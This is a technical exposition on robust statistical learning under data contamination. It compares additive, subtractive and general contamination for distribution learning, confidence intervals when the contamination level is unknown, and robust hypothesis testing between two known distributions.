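Afzali and colleagues also proved that a class with an agnostic learner of factor α has an approximately private agnostic learner of factor 8α² + 9α. The private learner publishes synthetic values one at a time, each from a fresh batch of data, and then runs the original learner on them. The values follow a distribution r that is within 8α · TV(o, C) of the data distribution o, up to an arbitrarily small error. This puts r within (8α + 1) · TV(o, C) of the class, so the final run adds an error of at most α(8α + 1) · TV(o, C). The two errors sum to (8α² + 9α) · TV(o, C). For α = 3 the factor is 99, so the guarantee is trivial once o is more than about 1% away from the class.

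Every class that can be learned after removal is agnostically learnable, so it can also be learned privately after removal. Ben-David and colleagues left open in 2023 whether every class learnable under approximate privacy can also be learned privately when an adversary adds data. The result does not settle that question, because it does not apply to the indicator class, which has no agnostic learner. Starting from a learner that withstands only addition does not help, because r need not be a mixture of a member of C with foreign data.

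A different argument shows that the answer is yes. The additive-contamination learner that tries all subsets is not private, because each record belongs to half of the subsets. We can instead split the data into disjoint blocks of m records, where m is the number of draws a private learner needs on clean data, and run that learner on every block. Changing one record then affects only one candidate. If at most a third of the data is foreign, each block is entirely clean with probability at least (2/3)^m. With enough blocks, at least one very probably yields a good candidate, and the purely private selection rule can choose among the candidates using fresh data. The error for the observed target is at most 3η + ε. This bound is trivial when η is above one third, so that case needs no argument.

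Together with the 2026 theorem, this implies that every learnable class is privately learnable under additive contamination. The number of draws needed is finite but impractically large. For blocks of size m = 1,000, when a third of the data is foreign, only about one block in 10¹⁷⁶ is clean.

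## Does the learner need to know how much of the data is contaminated?

None of the learners so far has known the contamination level η, and knowing it would help them little. A class that is learnable at every known level is also learnable at an unknown one, with an error factor at most two or three times as large. Classes that removal makes unlearnable remain unlearnable even when η is known. Knowing η matters much more when the learner must also state how large its error might be.

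### A separate guarantee for each level

In the known-level models, we fix η first. Ben-David and colleagues call C η-additively α-robustly learnable if there are a learner A and a function n(ε, δ) such that, for every p in C, every q and every ε and δ, a sample of n(ε, δ) draws from o = (1 − η)p + ηq gives

TV(A(S), o) ≤ αη + ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

For removal, the guarantee must hold for every o such that (1 − η)o + ηq is in C for some q. For general contamination, it must hold for every o within distance η of C.

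The inequality is the same as before, but the order of the quantifiers is different. One learner and one sample size must work for all η when the level is unknown, but both can depend on η when it is known.

Data contaminated at a level below η also count as contaminated at level η, so the learner only needs to know an upper limit on the level. But the guarantee does not improve when the actual level is lower. If a learner is designed for 10% foreign data, its guarantee is still 0.1α + ε when only 1% is foreign.

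A class can be robustly learnable at one contamination level even if it cannot be learned to arbitrary accuracy from clean data. Success at level η guarantees only an error of αη + ε on clean data, and more samples do not reduce αη. For example, take all distributions that give the point (0, 0) probability 0.9 and spread the other 0.1 evenly over an unknown finite set. A learner that always outputs the point mass at (0, 0) is within 0.1 of each of them. Contamination at level 0.1 adds at most another 0.1, for a total of 0.2, so the class is 2-robustly learnable at this level in all three models. But by Lechner and Ben-David's lemma, no learner can guarantee an error below 0.0125 on this class, even from clean data.

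If a class is α-robustly learnable at every positive contamination level η with the same α, it is learnable. To reach accuracy ε on clean data, we run the learner for level η = ε/(2α) with target accuracy ε/2. The equivalence between clean-data learnability and additive robustness therefore holds for known levels only if "robust" means robust at every level. The factor α must also be the same at every level, because every class would qualify with α = 1/η.

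### Trying every level

To do without η, the learner can try many guesses and use fresh data to choose among the results. Let the guesses be

ε/(8α), 2ε/(8α), 3ε/(8α), ...

and run the known-level learner for each of them with accuracy ε/8. Let η be the true level and η′ the first guess that is not below it. The data also count as contaminated at level η′, which is at most ε/(8α) above η, so the learner for this guess has an error of at most

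αη′ + ε/8 ≤ αη + ε/4.

The minimum-distance rule then chooses an output with error at most

3(αη + ε/4) + ε/4 = 3αη + ε.

Ben-David and colleagues prove this for all three models. With a factor-2 selection rule, such as Kale and colleagues' rule, the result is 2αη + ε.

Guesses above 1/α are unnecessary because the guarantee is trivial there. That leaves 8/ε guesses, or 80 for ε = 0.1, and choosing among 80 candidates takes about 40,000 draws for δ = 0.05. The original proof gives each guess its own part of the sample. The guesses can also share one part, because only the learner for η′ has to succeed. That part needs to be only as large as the largest sample any guess requires. The grid must be finite because the sample size for level η may grow without limit as η approaches 0.

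The conversion isn't needed for additive contamination, because the learner that tries all subsets doesn't use η. With the better selection step, this learner comes within η + ε of the clean target. When η = 0.1, the class of distributions that are uniform on nine of ten outcomes forces an error of η even if the learner knows η. So in the worst case, knowing η does not improve the factor for the clean target.

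### Choosing without fresh data

Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar had already shown in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (2022) how to modify almost any robust estimation algorithm so that it no longer needs η as an input. Their method compares only the algorithm's own outputs.

Suppose the algorithm takes a guess β of the contamination level and returns an estimate x_β of some target x. The estimates can be numbers, vectors, distributions or any other objects with a distance d between them. If β is at least the true level η, the estimate is within a known distance f(β) of x, where f increases with β. If β is less than η, the estimate can be anything.

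The pairwise rule outputs the estimate for the smallest guess b such that

d(x_b, x_β) ≤ f(b) + f(β) for every larger guess β.

To see why this works, suppose first that η is one of the guesses. Every estimate from η upwards is within its own bound of x, so η passes the test, and the chosen guess b is at most η. Since b also passed its comparison with η,

d(x_b, x) ≤ d(x_b, x_η) + d(x_η, x) ≤ f(b) + f(η) + f(η) ≤ 3f(η).

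The ball-intersection rule does better. It takes the ball of radius f(β) around each estimate x_β, finds the smallest guess for which its ball and the balls of all larger guesses share a common point, and outputs any such point. The target x lies in all the balls from η upwards, so the selected guess is at most η. The output is therefore in the ball around x_η, and so is x, so they are at most 2f(η) apart. In some spaces a common point is hard to compute, whereas the pairwise rule needs only the distances between the estimates.

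Suppose a hospital wants to know its patients' average stay, which is really 5 days, and a tenth of its files are foreign. An algorithm with f(β) = 2β gives these results for three guesses:

| Guess β | Error bound | Estimate in days | Ball |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 4.60 | 4.50 to 4.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.85 | 4.65 to 5.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.05 | 4.65 to 5.45 |

The first guess is too low, and its estimate is off by 0.4 instead of 0.1. The estimate, 4.60, still passes the pairwise test because it is 0.25 from the second estimate (0.3 is allowed) and 0.45 from the third (0.5 is allowed). The pairwise rule therefore outputs 4.60, and the error of 0.4 is within its guarantee of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The three balls all contain the points from 4.65 to 4.70, so the other rule's error is at most 0.35, within its guarantee of 0.4. If the first estimate had been 4.30, it would have failed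 both tests, and the pairwise rule would have chosen 4.85. A guess that is too low can pass only if its estimate is close to the reliable ones.

No rule that uses only the estimates and their error bounds can guarantee a factor c below 2. Suppose there are two estimates on the line, 1.01 with error bound 0.01 and 0 with error bound 1. If both are reliable, the target could be 1, and the output must be within 0.01c of it. If only the second is reliable, the target could be −1, and the output must be within c of it. The output is the same in both cases and the targets are 2 apart, so 1.01c must be at least 2. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller ε, and 1.01 with 1 + ε, brings the lower bound on c as close to 2 as we like. A learner with fresh data can also check its candidates against those data, so this argument does not prove that the factor 2 is necessary in distribution learning.

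In practice η will lie between two guesses. Jain and colleagues start from the highest level the algorithm tolerates and divide repeatedly by a constant θ > 1 until f falls to ε. The error is then at most c times the larger of f(θη) and ε, where c is 2 or 3. For f(β) = 3β, a highest level of 1/3 and ε = 0.01, this takes 50 guesses with θ = 1.1 and 8 with θ = 2, but f(θη) increases from 1.1f(η) to 2f(η).

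This method requires more of the algorithm than selection from fresh data does. All estimates from η upwards must be good, not just one, and f must be known. But the method works for means and other parameters as well as for distributions, for the clean target, and against adversaries who see the sample. Jain and colleagues also treat a case in which f is not fully known, where they estimate the probability of a connection in a random graph when an adversary controls the connections of some nodes. The error bound depends on the probability being estimated, so they first run the algorithm at the highest level for a rough estimate, and then use this estimate to compute the bounds.

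### When the variance is unknown too

The method breaks down if a second quantity is unknown. For example, when estimating the mean of a distribution with standard deviation σ, we can achieve an error on the order of σ√η if we know η or σ. If we know η, we discard a fraction η of the sample at each end and average the rest. If we know σ, we repeatedly discard the value farthest from the average until the spread of the remaining values is on the order of σ.

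Jain and colleagues show that no algorithm achieves this error if both are unknown. Suppose nine tenths of the values are 0 and one tenth are 21. The clean distribution might always produce 0, and every 21 might be contamination. Then σ = 0, and a guarantee of Cσ√η + 1 requires an output of at most 1, whatever the constant C. But all the data might instead be clean. Then η = 0, the mean is 2.1, and the output must be at least 1.1. No output satisfies both requirements, and more data do not help because the observed distribution is the same in both cases.

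Both rules require that the higher of two guesses is always safer. This is true when there is only one unknown, but with two, a guess of high η and low σ can't be ranked by safety against one of low η and high σ.

Distribution learning with the observed target avoids this problem because selection from fresh data does not require such an order. If a learner needs separate levels for removal and addition, we can run it on a grid of pairs of levels and select among the outputs as before. Jain and colleagues' example depends on recovering a clean mean with an error that must be zero when σ = 0, even if a tenth of the data is foreign.

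### Removal at a known level

Knowing how much is missing does not tell the learner what is missing. For every α, Ben-David and colleagues construct a class that is learnable from clean data but not subtractively α-robustly learnable at any known level η with

0 < η ≤ 1/(16α).

Their theorem as printed includes η = 0, which must be excluded because nothing is missing there and the class is learnable.

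The construction is the indicator class with g(t) = 32αt². For a given η, let j be the largest whole number with η ≤ 1/(16αj). Then η is at least 1/(32αj), which equals j/g(j). At this level the adversary can delete the indicator of qᵢⱼ, along with just enough of the common point to leave

(1 − 1/j) D(0, 0) + (1/j) U(Aᵢ × {2j + 1}).

By the lemma about unknown sets, for any fixed number of draws there is a set Aᵢ for which the learner's error is at least 1/(8j) with probability at least 1/7. The guarantee allows an error of at most αη + ε ≤ 1/(16j) + ε, which is less than 1/(8j) whenever ε < 1/(16j), so any such ε gives a contradiction.

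For α = 3, the theorem covers all levels up to about 2%. Suppose the learner knows that at most a thousandth of the data is missing. Then j = 20, and the guarantee requires an error of at most 0.003 + ε, but by the lemma the error must be at least 0.00625. With larger sets, this lower bound rises to nearly 0.05.

The class depends on α, whereas in the unknown-level model a single class fails for every α. At one fixed level, no class can fail for every α, since α = 1/η makes the guarantee trivial. But if the range of levels may shrink faster as α grows, a single class fails for every α here too. With g(t) = t², the adversary at level η can delete any indicator with j ≥ 1/√η, which leaves a weight of about √η on the unknown set. The lemma then rules out every α ≥ 1 at all positive levels up to 1/(100α²).

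A class that is subtractively α-robustly learnable at a known level η is also learnable under general contamination at that level, with the same factors as when the level is unknown.

### Stating how large the error may be

A user can work out an estimate's accuracy from a guarantee of αη + ε only if they know η. A hospital that reports an average stay may also want a confidence interval, a range computed from the data that contains the true mean with, say, 95% probability. Not knowing η widens this interval by far more than a constant factor.

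Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, studied normal data with variance 1, an unknown mean and additive contamination. The sample median estimates the mean with an error on the order of 1/√n + η, and computing it doesn't require η. If η is known, this bound immediately gives an interval of the same order, which is the best possible. If the user knows only that η is at most 0.05, the shortest interval that is always valid has length on the order of

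1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/η)).

The first term remains even if the data are clean. Halving it requires quadrupling log n, so a user with 10,000 draws would need 10¹⁶. If the user knew the data were clean, 40,000 draws would be enough to halve the error.

The reason is that clean data can look like contaminated data with a different mean. Let φ be the standard normal density, and suppose an adversary wants data with mean r to look like clean data with mean 0. The foreign 5% must then supply the difference

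φ(x) − 0.95φ(x − r).

This is possible wherever the difference is not negative, which holds up to about x = 0.05/r, so the adversary fails only in the tail beyond that point. The largest of n normal values is typically near √(2 log n), so if r is somewhat smaller than 0.05/√(2 log n), the failure almost never shows in the sample.

For r = 0.01, the difference becomes negative at about x = 5.13, and the total shortfall beyond it is less than 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even with 100 million draws, no test can reliably distinguish the two cases. An interval that contains the true mean 95% of the time in both cases must therefore contain both 0 and 0.01 at least 87% of the time when the data are clean. Whenever it contains both, it is at least 0.01 long, which is about 25 times the length of the usual interval for clean data.

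Luo and Gao also construct an interval of the optimal order. For a number t, they take the sample value below which a fraction 2(1 − Φ(t)) of the data lies, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal value is at most t. Adding t gives an estimate of the mean from the lower tail. Foreign data can push this estimate far down but not far up, so with high probability it exceeds the mean by at most 2/t, whatever η is. Subtracting 2/t gives a valid lower limit. They compute this limit for a range of t and keep the highest, then find the upper limit in the same way from the upper tail. A large t gives a small margin, but a few foreign values are enough to push the estimate far down. If η is small, large values of t still give useful limits, so the interval is short.

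The guaranteed lengths are still large. With unlimited data, the interval is at most 1.7 standard deviations long when 1% of the data is foreign, and at most 0.84 when one value in a million is. The theory determines the optimal length only up to a constant.

How much the learner loses by not knowing the contamination level also depends on the shape of the clean distribution. Under the Laplace distribution, whose density falls off as e^(−|x − θ|) around its center θ, a shift by r changes the density by a factor of at most e^r at every point. For r up to about 0.051, the adversary can therefore exactly imitate clean data with a shifted center, even in the tail. No valid interval can be reliably shorter than 0.051, even with infinitely many clean draws. Yet for estimating the center, normal and Laplace data are equally hard up to a constant.

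Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extended the result to normal distributions in d dimensions, with a region in place of the interval. Their optimal region takes time exponential in d to compute. They also found that algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages need either exponentially many averages or a sample of size d^(cm), for some constant c, to achieve a diameter on the order of 1/√m. For estimation alone, an efficient algorithm achieves the best rate without knowing η.

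| Clean distribution | Optimal size, η known | Optimal size, η unknown but at most 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, one dimension | 1/√n + η | 1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/η)) |
| Normal, d dimensions | √(d/n) + η | 1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/η)) |
| Laplace, one dimension | 1/√n + η | a constant |

The sizes in the table are up to constant factors and for a fixed level of confidence.

Not knowing the contamination level η can lengthen confidence intervals even when the adversary is restricted. In *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, Wang, Chai and Gao (2026) assume that contaminated values have arbitrary means but the same normal measurement noise as the clean ones. Not knowing η still lengthens the intervals in this model, but it does not change the estimation rate. If the noise variance σ² is also unknown, no valid interval from n observations can be shorter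 than the order of σn^(−1/8), so halving this limit takes 256 times as much data.

### Assuming the wrong level

Many robust algorithms require the user to specify the contamination level, and the user may get it wrong. How much this matters depends on the task. When the learner has to tell two known distributions apart, even a slight error in the level can sharply increase the number of samples needed. In *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, Anderson and Phillips (2025) measured the effect on mean estimation by keeping the true level at 0.20 and varying the assumed level from 0.01 to 0.46. They used normal data, by default 500 points in 500 dimensions, and tested four combinations of covariance and contamination, one of which removed data.

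Most of the methods gave nearly the same error at every assumed level. The exceptions depended on how each algorithm uses the level:

| Method | What the assumed level controls | Effect of a wrong level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eigenvalue filtering | a small tolerance in the test for outliers | almost none |
| Quantum entropy scoring | the share of points discarded per round | almost none, unless the algorithm stops early |
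| Projected gradient descent | how far the weights of the points may vary | larger error if the level is too low |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | the total share of points discarded | larger error in two of the four settings as the level rises |

In those two settings, a trimmed mean that assumed a high level of contamination did worse than the plain average. In the one with missing data, trimming discards still more of the sample.

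The two methods in the table that hardly depend on the contamination level keep discarding points until the spread of the data in every direction is about what a clean sample would show. This stopping rule determines how much to discard, but it works only because the clean covariance is known or its overall scale can be estimated, just as knowing σ makes up for not knowing η in Jain and colleagues' example. When Anderson and Phillips applied eigenvalue filtering to image embeddings, which need not be normal, its error was far larger than that of the plain average.

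## How do the models compare when only two known distributions must be told apart?

When the class contains only two distributions, p and q, learning becomes a test. The learner knows both exactly, receives a sample from a contaminated version of one, and must decide which one it was. Every finite class is robustly learnable, so this pair can be learned in all three models. At the same level, subtractive contamination does the least harm in this case.

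### When two distributions can look identical

If an adversary can turn both p and q into the same distribution o, no number of draws will tell them apart. Under additive contamination, o(x) must be at least (1 − η)p(x) and at least (1 − η)q(x), so it must be at least 1 − η times the larger of the two. The smaller values of p and q sum to 1 − TV(p, q) and all values together sum to 2, so the larger ones sum to 1 + TV(p, q). A suitable o therefore exists exactly when

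(1 − η)(1 + TV(p, q)) ≤ 1, or TV(p, q) ≤ η/(1 − η).

Under removal, o(x) can be at most the smaller of p(x) and q(x), divided by 1 − η. These upper limits leave room for a whole distribution exactly when

(1 − TV(p, q))/(1 − η) ≥ 1, or TV(p, q) ≤ η.

Under general contamination, o must be within η of both p and q. By the triangle inequality, this requires TV(p, q) ≤ 2η, and the average (p + q)/2 is then within η of both. The University of Washington lecture proves impossibility only for distances up to η, because its adversary moves one distribution all the way to the other. Moving each distribution halfway extends the result to distances up to 2η.

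The two hospitals from the introduction, with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.25, 0.45), are 0.25 apart. Adding foreign files at level 0.2 can make their distributions identical, with both becoming (0.4, 0.24, 0.36). Doing this by removing files alone requires a level of 0.25, and general contamination requires only 0.125.

These thresholds also give lower bounds on the error in estimating the clean target. When contamination makes p and q look identical, any output is off from at least one of them by at least half the distance between them.

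| Model | Largest distance that contamination can hide | At η = 0.1 | Error it forces for the clean target | At η = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | η/(1 − η) | 0.111 | η/(2(1 − η)) | 0.056 |
| Subtractive | η | 0.100 | η/2 | 0.050 |
| General | 2η | 0.200 | η | 0.100 |

On a finite domain, a learner that knows η can match these bounds when the class contains only p and q. If p and q are too close to tell apart, the learner outputs their average. Otherwise, it can identify the right one from enough draws.

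The difference between the models disappears in larger classes. Suppose k distributions share a common part of weight 1 − η, and each gives the remaining η to an outcome of its own. Removing that outcome makes all k look the same. Any output gives at least one of these k outcomes a probability of at most 1/k, so its error is at least η − 1/k when the true distribution is the one with that outcome. For large k this is nearly η, as under general contamination. The class of distributions that are uniform on all but one outcome gave the same bound for addition.

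### How many draws a test needs

If p and q are farther apart than the threshold, enough draws will separate them. Vallinayagam and colleagues study how many that takes. They define the sample size of a test as the smallest number of draws for which the worst-case probabilities of the two possible mistakes add up to at most 1/10. Without contamination, this number is on the order of 1/H²(p, q), where

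H²(p, q) = Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))²

is the squared Hellinger distance. It lies between TV(p, q)² and 2 TV(p, q). Two distributions at total variation distance 0.001 may therefore need anything from about a thousand draws to about a million, up to constants.

The range is so wide because the same difference in probability adds much more to H² when the outcome is rare than when it is common. An outcome with probability 0.02 under p and 0 under q adds 0.02 to H². A shift from 0.5 to 0.48 is just as large in total variation but adds only 0.0002.

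If the contamination level is at most a quarter of TV(p, q), the sample size stays within this range. Such contamination removes at most half of the margin of the Scheffé test for two candidates, and about 24/TV(p, q)² draws are enough for the test in all three models. If the level is at most H²(p, q)/9, contamination changes the sample size by no more than a constant factor.

### The least favourable pair

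Between these extremes, the sample size depends on the worst the adversary can do. Suppose p* and q* each come from one of the two sets of possible contaminated distributions. The pair is least favourable if, at every threshold, no other distributions in the two sets give the likelihood-ratio test between p* and q* a higher probability of error. A pair that is least favourable for one draw is also least favourable for n draws. If such a pair exists, the learner can ignore the contamination and test p* against q*, which takes on the order of 1/H²(p*, q*) draws.

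Such pairs do not always exist. Gül (2026) notes in *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* that there are none for sets defined by Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. Huber proved in 1965 that they do exist for additive and general contamination, and that the best test is a clipped likelihood-ratio test. The ordinary test multiplies the ratios p(x)/q(x) over the sample. The clipped test first raises every ratio below some c < 1 to c and lowers every ratio above some d > 1 to d, so that no single record can determine the outcome.

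The pairs for additive and subtractive contamination are mirror images:

| Model | p* | q* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | (1 − η) · max(p, cq) | (1 − η) · max(q, p/d) |
| Subtractive | min(p, dq)/(1 − η) | min(q, p/c)/(1 − η) |

An adversary who adds data to p puts them where p is unusually small compared with q, and one who removes data takes them from where p is unusually large. Under general contamination the adversary does both. Where p(x)/q(x) exceeds d, the pair divides the sum p(x) + q(x) in the ratio d to 1. Where p(x)/q(x) is below c, the ratio is c to 1, and elsewhere p and q are unchanged. The clips c and d are the values that make each distribution in the pair sum to 1.

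The test wrongly rejects p when the ratios p(x)/q(x) are low. Under removal, p* is the worst case for p because it makes low ratios as likely as possible. For any t between c and d, consider the event that p(x)/q(x) is below t. After data are removed from p, this event's probability is at most its probability under p divided by 1 − η. The distribution p* reaches this limit because it lacks only data with ratios above d. The same argument with the roles of p and q exchanged shows that q* is the worst case for q.

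If more than η of p's probability lies on outcomes that q never produces, no finite d works. Even if the adversary removes as many of these outcomes as the level allows, any that remain prove that the data came from p.

Vallinayagam and colleagues write the subtractive bound as (1 + ε)p, so their formulas look slightly different. Their threshold for identical data is ε/(1 + ε), which equals η.

Gül derived the least favourable pair for removal in February 2026. Vallinayagam and colleagues presented it as new in May and found it surprising that nobody had worked it out earlier. The pair's existence also follows from earlier work on the band model that Kassam proposed in 1981, in which the density of the data may be anything between a lower and an upper limit. Fauß and Zoubir (2015), in *Old Bands, New Tracks*, proved that every such band has a least favourable pair, and removal is the band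 from 0 to p/(1 − η). The new contribution of Vallinayagam and colleagues is the analysis of sample sizes.

Gül also gives the pair for general contamination when the levels for p and q differ, which Vallinayagam and colleagues still list as unknown.

When a density is bounded both above and below, the best test may not be a clipped one. Fauß and Zoubir take two normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 2, and let each density fall to 0.8 times its nominal value. The best test clips the likelihood ratio if the density can also rise to ten times its nominal value. With an upper limit of 1.5 times, the best test instead ignores observations that barely favour either distribution and reduces the weight of strong ones without capping it.

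### Three outcomes

Vallinayagam and colleagues compare the models on a pair with only three outcomes. For a small number s,

p = (0.5 − 10s, 0.5 + 8s, 2s) and q = (0.5, 0.5, 0).

With s = 0.01, this gives p = (0.40, 0.58, 0.02) and q = (0.5, 0.5, 0), which are at distance 0.1. The third outcome is rare but by far the best evidence, since it never occurs under q. It contributes 2s to H²(p, q), while the other two contribute only on the order of s².

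General contamination at level s cancels this evidence. If p is true, the adversary relabels half of the third outcomes as first ones. If q is true, it relabels 0.01 of the first outcomes as third ones. The learner sees one of

(0.41, 0.58, 0.01) and (0.49, 0.50, 0.01),

and the third outcome says nothing about which. The differences that remain are of order s on common outcomes, so the test needs on the order of 1/s² draws.

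Additive contamination at the same level can raise the probability of the third outcome to 0.01 under q, but cannot lower it below 0.0198 under p. Removal can lower it to 0.0101 under p but cannot make the outcome appear under q, so a learner can answer p if the third outcome appears and q if it doesn't. This rule is never wrong when q is true, and with 227 draws it is wrong less than a tenth of the time when p is true. In both models, the sample size needed is on the order of 1/s.

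The table gives 1/H²(p*, q*), the required sample size up to a constant factor. It includes a much smaller s as well as s = 0.01, because 0.01 is too large to show the difference in order clearly.

| Contamination at level s | s = 0.01 | s = 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35 | 5,000 |
| Subtractive | 56 | 9,900 |
| Additive | 111 | 56,000 |
| General | 154 | 1,560,000 |

At s = 0.01, the shifts in the two common outcomes still supply much of the evidence. When s is a hundred times smaller, general contamination requires ten thousand times as many draws, while removal requires less than 200 times as many.

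### Equivalent after rescaling the level

An adversary who can only add data needs a level of about 2s to cancel the third outcome, because it has to raise q's probability to 2s instead of meeting p halfway. One who can only remove data also needs 2s, to delete the outcome from p altogether. Vallinayagam and colleagues proved that this relation holds for every pair. Write n_add(η), n_sub(η) and n_gen(η) for the sample sizes in the three models, and ≲ for "at most a constant times". Then

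n_add(η) ≲ n_gen(η) ≲ n_add(2η),

n_sub(η) ≲ n_gen(η) ≲ n_sub(2.01η),

n_sub(η) ≲ n_add(η) ≲ n_sub(1.01η).

The constants are the same for all p and q. The results assume that the levels are at most a quarter of TV(p, q), and the results for removal also assume that the levels are small. Any factor above 2 can replace 2.01, and any factor above 1 can replace 1.01, if the constants are made larger. Converting from the paper's definition of removal to the one used here changes the level only by a term of order η², and the inequalities still hold. The same rescalings, with a little slack, apply to adversaries who see the sample.

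One might expect a simpler proof in which an additive adversary at level 2η imitates a general one at level η. This is impossible, even with a much larger factor than 2. A general adversary at level η can completely erase an outcome of probability η, while an additive one always leaves some of it. The proof therefore compares the clips. In the additive model the upper clip d satisfies

Σ max(p − dq, 0) = dη/(1 − η),

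and for general contamination at level η/2 it satisfies

Σ max(p − dq, 0) = (1 + d)η/2.

Since d is greater than 1, the right side of the first equation is larger than that of the second. The left side falls as d grows, so the general model has the higher upper clip. By the same reasoning, its lower clip is also further from 1. Clips further from 1 preserve more of the evidence. At equal clips, the squared Hellinger distances in the two models differ by at most a factor of 2, so general contamination at level η/2 cannot require many more draws than addition at level η.

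This argument fails for removal, because removal's upper clip can be arbitrarily large or may not exist. Vallinayagam and colleagues handle outcomes with extreme ratios separately.

A model that limits the relative change in each probability is not equivalent to these three. If the adversary must keep every probability between 1 − Cη and 1 + Cη times its original value, it cannot erase the third outcome under p or create it under q. The sample size then stays on the order of 1/s for every constant C, while general contamination at level s requires on the order of 1/s².

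### Small changes in the level

If the rescaling factor is left out, the sample sizes can be far apart, because near certain levels they are extremely sensitive. On the three-point pair, the critical level is the one at which the third outcome stops being informative. It is s for general contamination, 2s for removal and 2s/(1 + 2s) for addition. For s = 0.0001, the values of 1/H²(p*, q*) just below this level are:

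| Share of the critical level | Subtractive | Additive | General |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 9,900 | 56,000 | 36,000 |
| 90% | 48,000 | 850,000 | 600,000 |
| 99% | 380,000 | 1,550,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 100% | 1,560,000 | 1,560,000 | 1,560,000 |

Under removal, raising the level from 0.00018 to 0.0002 multiplies the sample size by more than 30, and the jump is larger for smaller s. If the level is below the critical one by a small amount r, the third outcome keeps probability about r under p and none under q, so about 1/r draws are enough to reveal it. Under general contamination, the third outcome has probability s + r under one distribution and s − r under the other, which adds only about r²/s to H². The common outcomes contribute on the order of s² in both models. The third outcome therefore contributes most of H² under removal when r is well above s², but under general contamination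 only when r is well above s^1.5. Addition behaves like general contamination. In all three models, the sample size can grow by a power of 1/s while the relative change in the level tends to zero.

The 99% row also shows why the comparison between general and subtractive contamination needs a factor slightly above 2. The subtractive level in that row is exactly twice the general level, but general contamination requires four times as many draws. For suitable levels, this ratio of draws grows without limit as s shrinks.

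It doesn't matter that q gives the third outcome probability zero. If p gives it 3s and q gives it s, similar jumps occur.

This instability is limited to quadratic jumps as long as the level is at most a quarter of TV(p, q), because the sample size then stays between the orders of 1/TV(p, q) and 1/TV(p, q)². Increasing the level by at most η²/8 can reduce H²(p*, q*) by a factor of at most 4, because it moves each distribution by at most η²/8 in total variation, and so by at most η/2 in Hellinger distance, while p* and q* start at least 2η apart. It is unknown whether addition and general contamination allow jumps for increases between the orders of η² and η^1.5.

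The jumps rule out any general method for making a test slightly more robust with only a constant factor more data. Such a method exists for differential privacy, since running a test on a random tenth of the records makes it about ten times more private. This difference is compatible with the fact that private and robust tests can be converted into each other, because the robustness of a private test also depends on its sample size. A test from n draws with privacy parameter κ withstands contamination at a level on the order of 1/(κn). If n must grow in proportion to 1/κ over some range, κn stays constant there, and the learner can collect many times more data and become much more private without becoming more robust.

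The learners for larger classes show no such jumps. Choosing between candidates to accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε² draws at every level of contamination. Testing between two known distributions can take far fewer draws if a rare outcome reveals which one is correct, but contamination can remove this advantage.

### Assuming the wrong level in a test

A learner who knows only that the level lies between two values has to plan for the higher one. Near a critical level, this greatly increases the amount of data collected. With s = 0.0001, planning for a loss of 0.02% when the true loss is at most 0.018% means collecting more than 30 times as much data as necessary.

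Assuming too low a level can be worse. Suppose the learner assumes removal at level 0.00018, uses the clipped test for that level, and takes 200,000 draws. If the assumption is right, the third outcome appears about four times on average when p is true, and the test is wrong less than 2% of the time. If the true level is instead 0.0002, the third outcome never appears under either distribution, but the test still counts its absence as evidence for q. When p is true, each draw then lowers the log-likelihood ratio by about 0.000019 on average, which adds up to 3.7 over the whole sample. The standard deviation of the sum is only about 0.7, so the test almost always returns q. As the sample grows, the probability of error when p is true tends to 1.

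Addition and general contamination can cause the opposite mistake, because they can make the third outcome appear under q more often than the test allows for, and each appearance is treated as evidence for p. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that the collapse can occur in all three models even when the relative error in the assumed level is arbitrarily small. On the three-point pair, it occurs when the learner underestimates the level by somewhat more than order s² for removal, s^1.5 for addition and s^(4/3) for general contamination.

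The calibrated test fails here even though the data can still distinguish p from q. The Scheffé test works at every contamination level up to TV(p, q)/4 and doesn't use η. For s = 0.0001 it takes about 24 million draws, compared with 200,000 for the calibrated test. A learner who is unsure of the level can therefore guard against misjudging it by using the Scheffé test with a larger sample.

### Why removal is weak here and harmful to infinite classes

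Removal can raise the probability of an event by a factor of at most 1/(1 − η), so it cannot make a rare event common or an impossible event possible. Addition can give any event a probability of η. To hide a rare outcome that distinguishes p from q, a subtractive adversary needs a level high enough to delete nearly all occurrences of that outcome from p. Any occurrence that remains still shows that the data came from p, because the adversary cannot add the outcome to data from q.

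The class that Ben-David and colleagues used to show that removal can make learning impossible does not contradict this. With g(t) = t², for example, two members with j = 41 can have equally large sets that share half their elements. Deleting both indicators removes only 0.06% of the data and leaves the two distributions 1/84 apart. A learner who knows both sets can keep sampling until a number appears that belongs to only one of them, which happens within about 250 draws with probability 0.95.

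The difficulty arises when the learner doesn't have the two sets in advance. Removal barely changes the distance between any two members of the class, but without the indicator the learner has no short list of sets to choose from.

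## How large are the differences for Gaussians and other standard classes?

Gaussian (normal) distributions are a more typical class than a pair of known candidates or the class built around rare indicators. For one-dimensional Gaussians, the three models differ only by small constant factors. In many dimensions, the models also differ in the error that efficient algorithms can reach.

### The median and the mean

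Let the clean distribution be normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which we can take to be 0, and suppose the sample is so large that sampling error is negligible. The learner estimates the mean by the median, the value m with half of the observed probability on each side. Write Φ(m) for the probability that a standard normal value is at most m. To push the median up as far as possible at level η, the adversary does the following:

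- Under additive contamination, it places all the foreign data far to the right. The clean data below m must then make up half of the total, so (1 − η)Φ(m) = 1/2.
- Under subtractive contamination, it deletes the lowest fraction η. Half of the rest lies below m, so Φ(m) = η + (1 − η)/2.
- Under general contamination, it moves the lowest fraction η far to the right, so Φ(m) = 1/2 + η.

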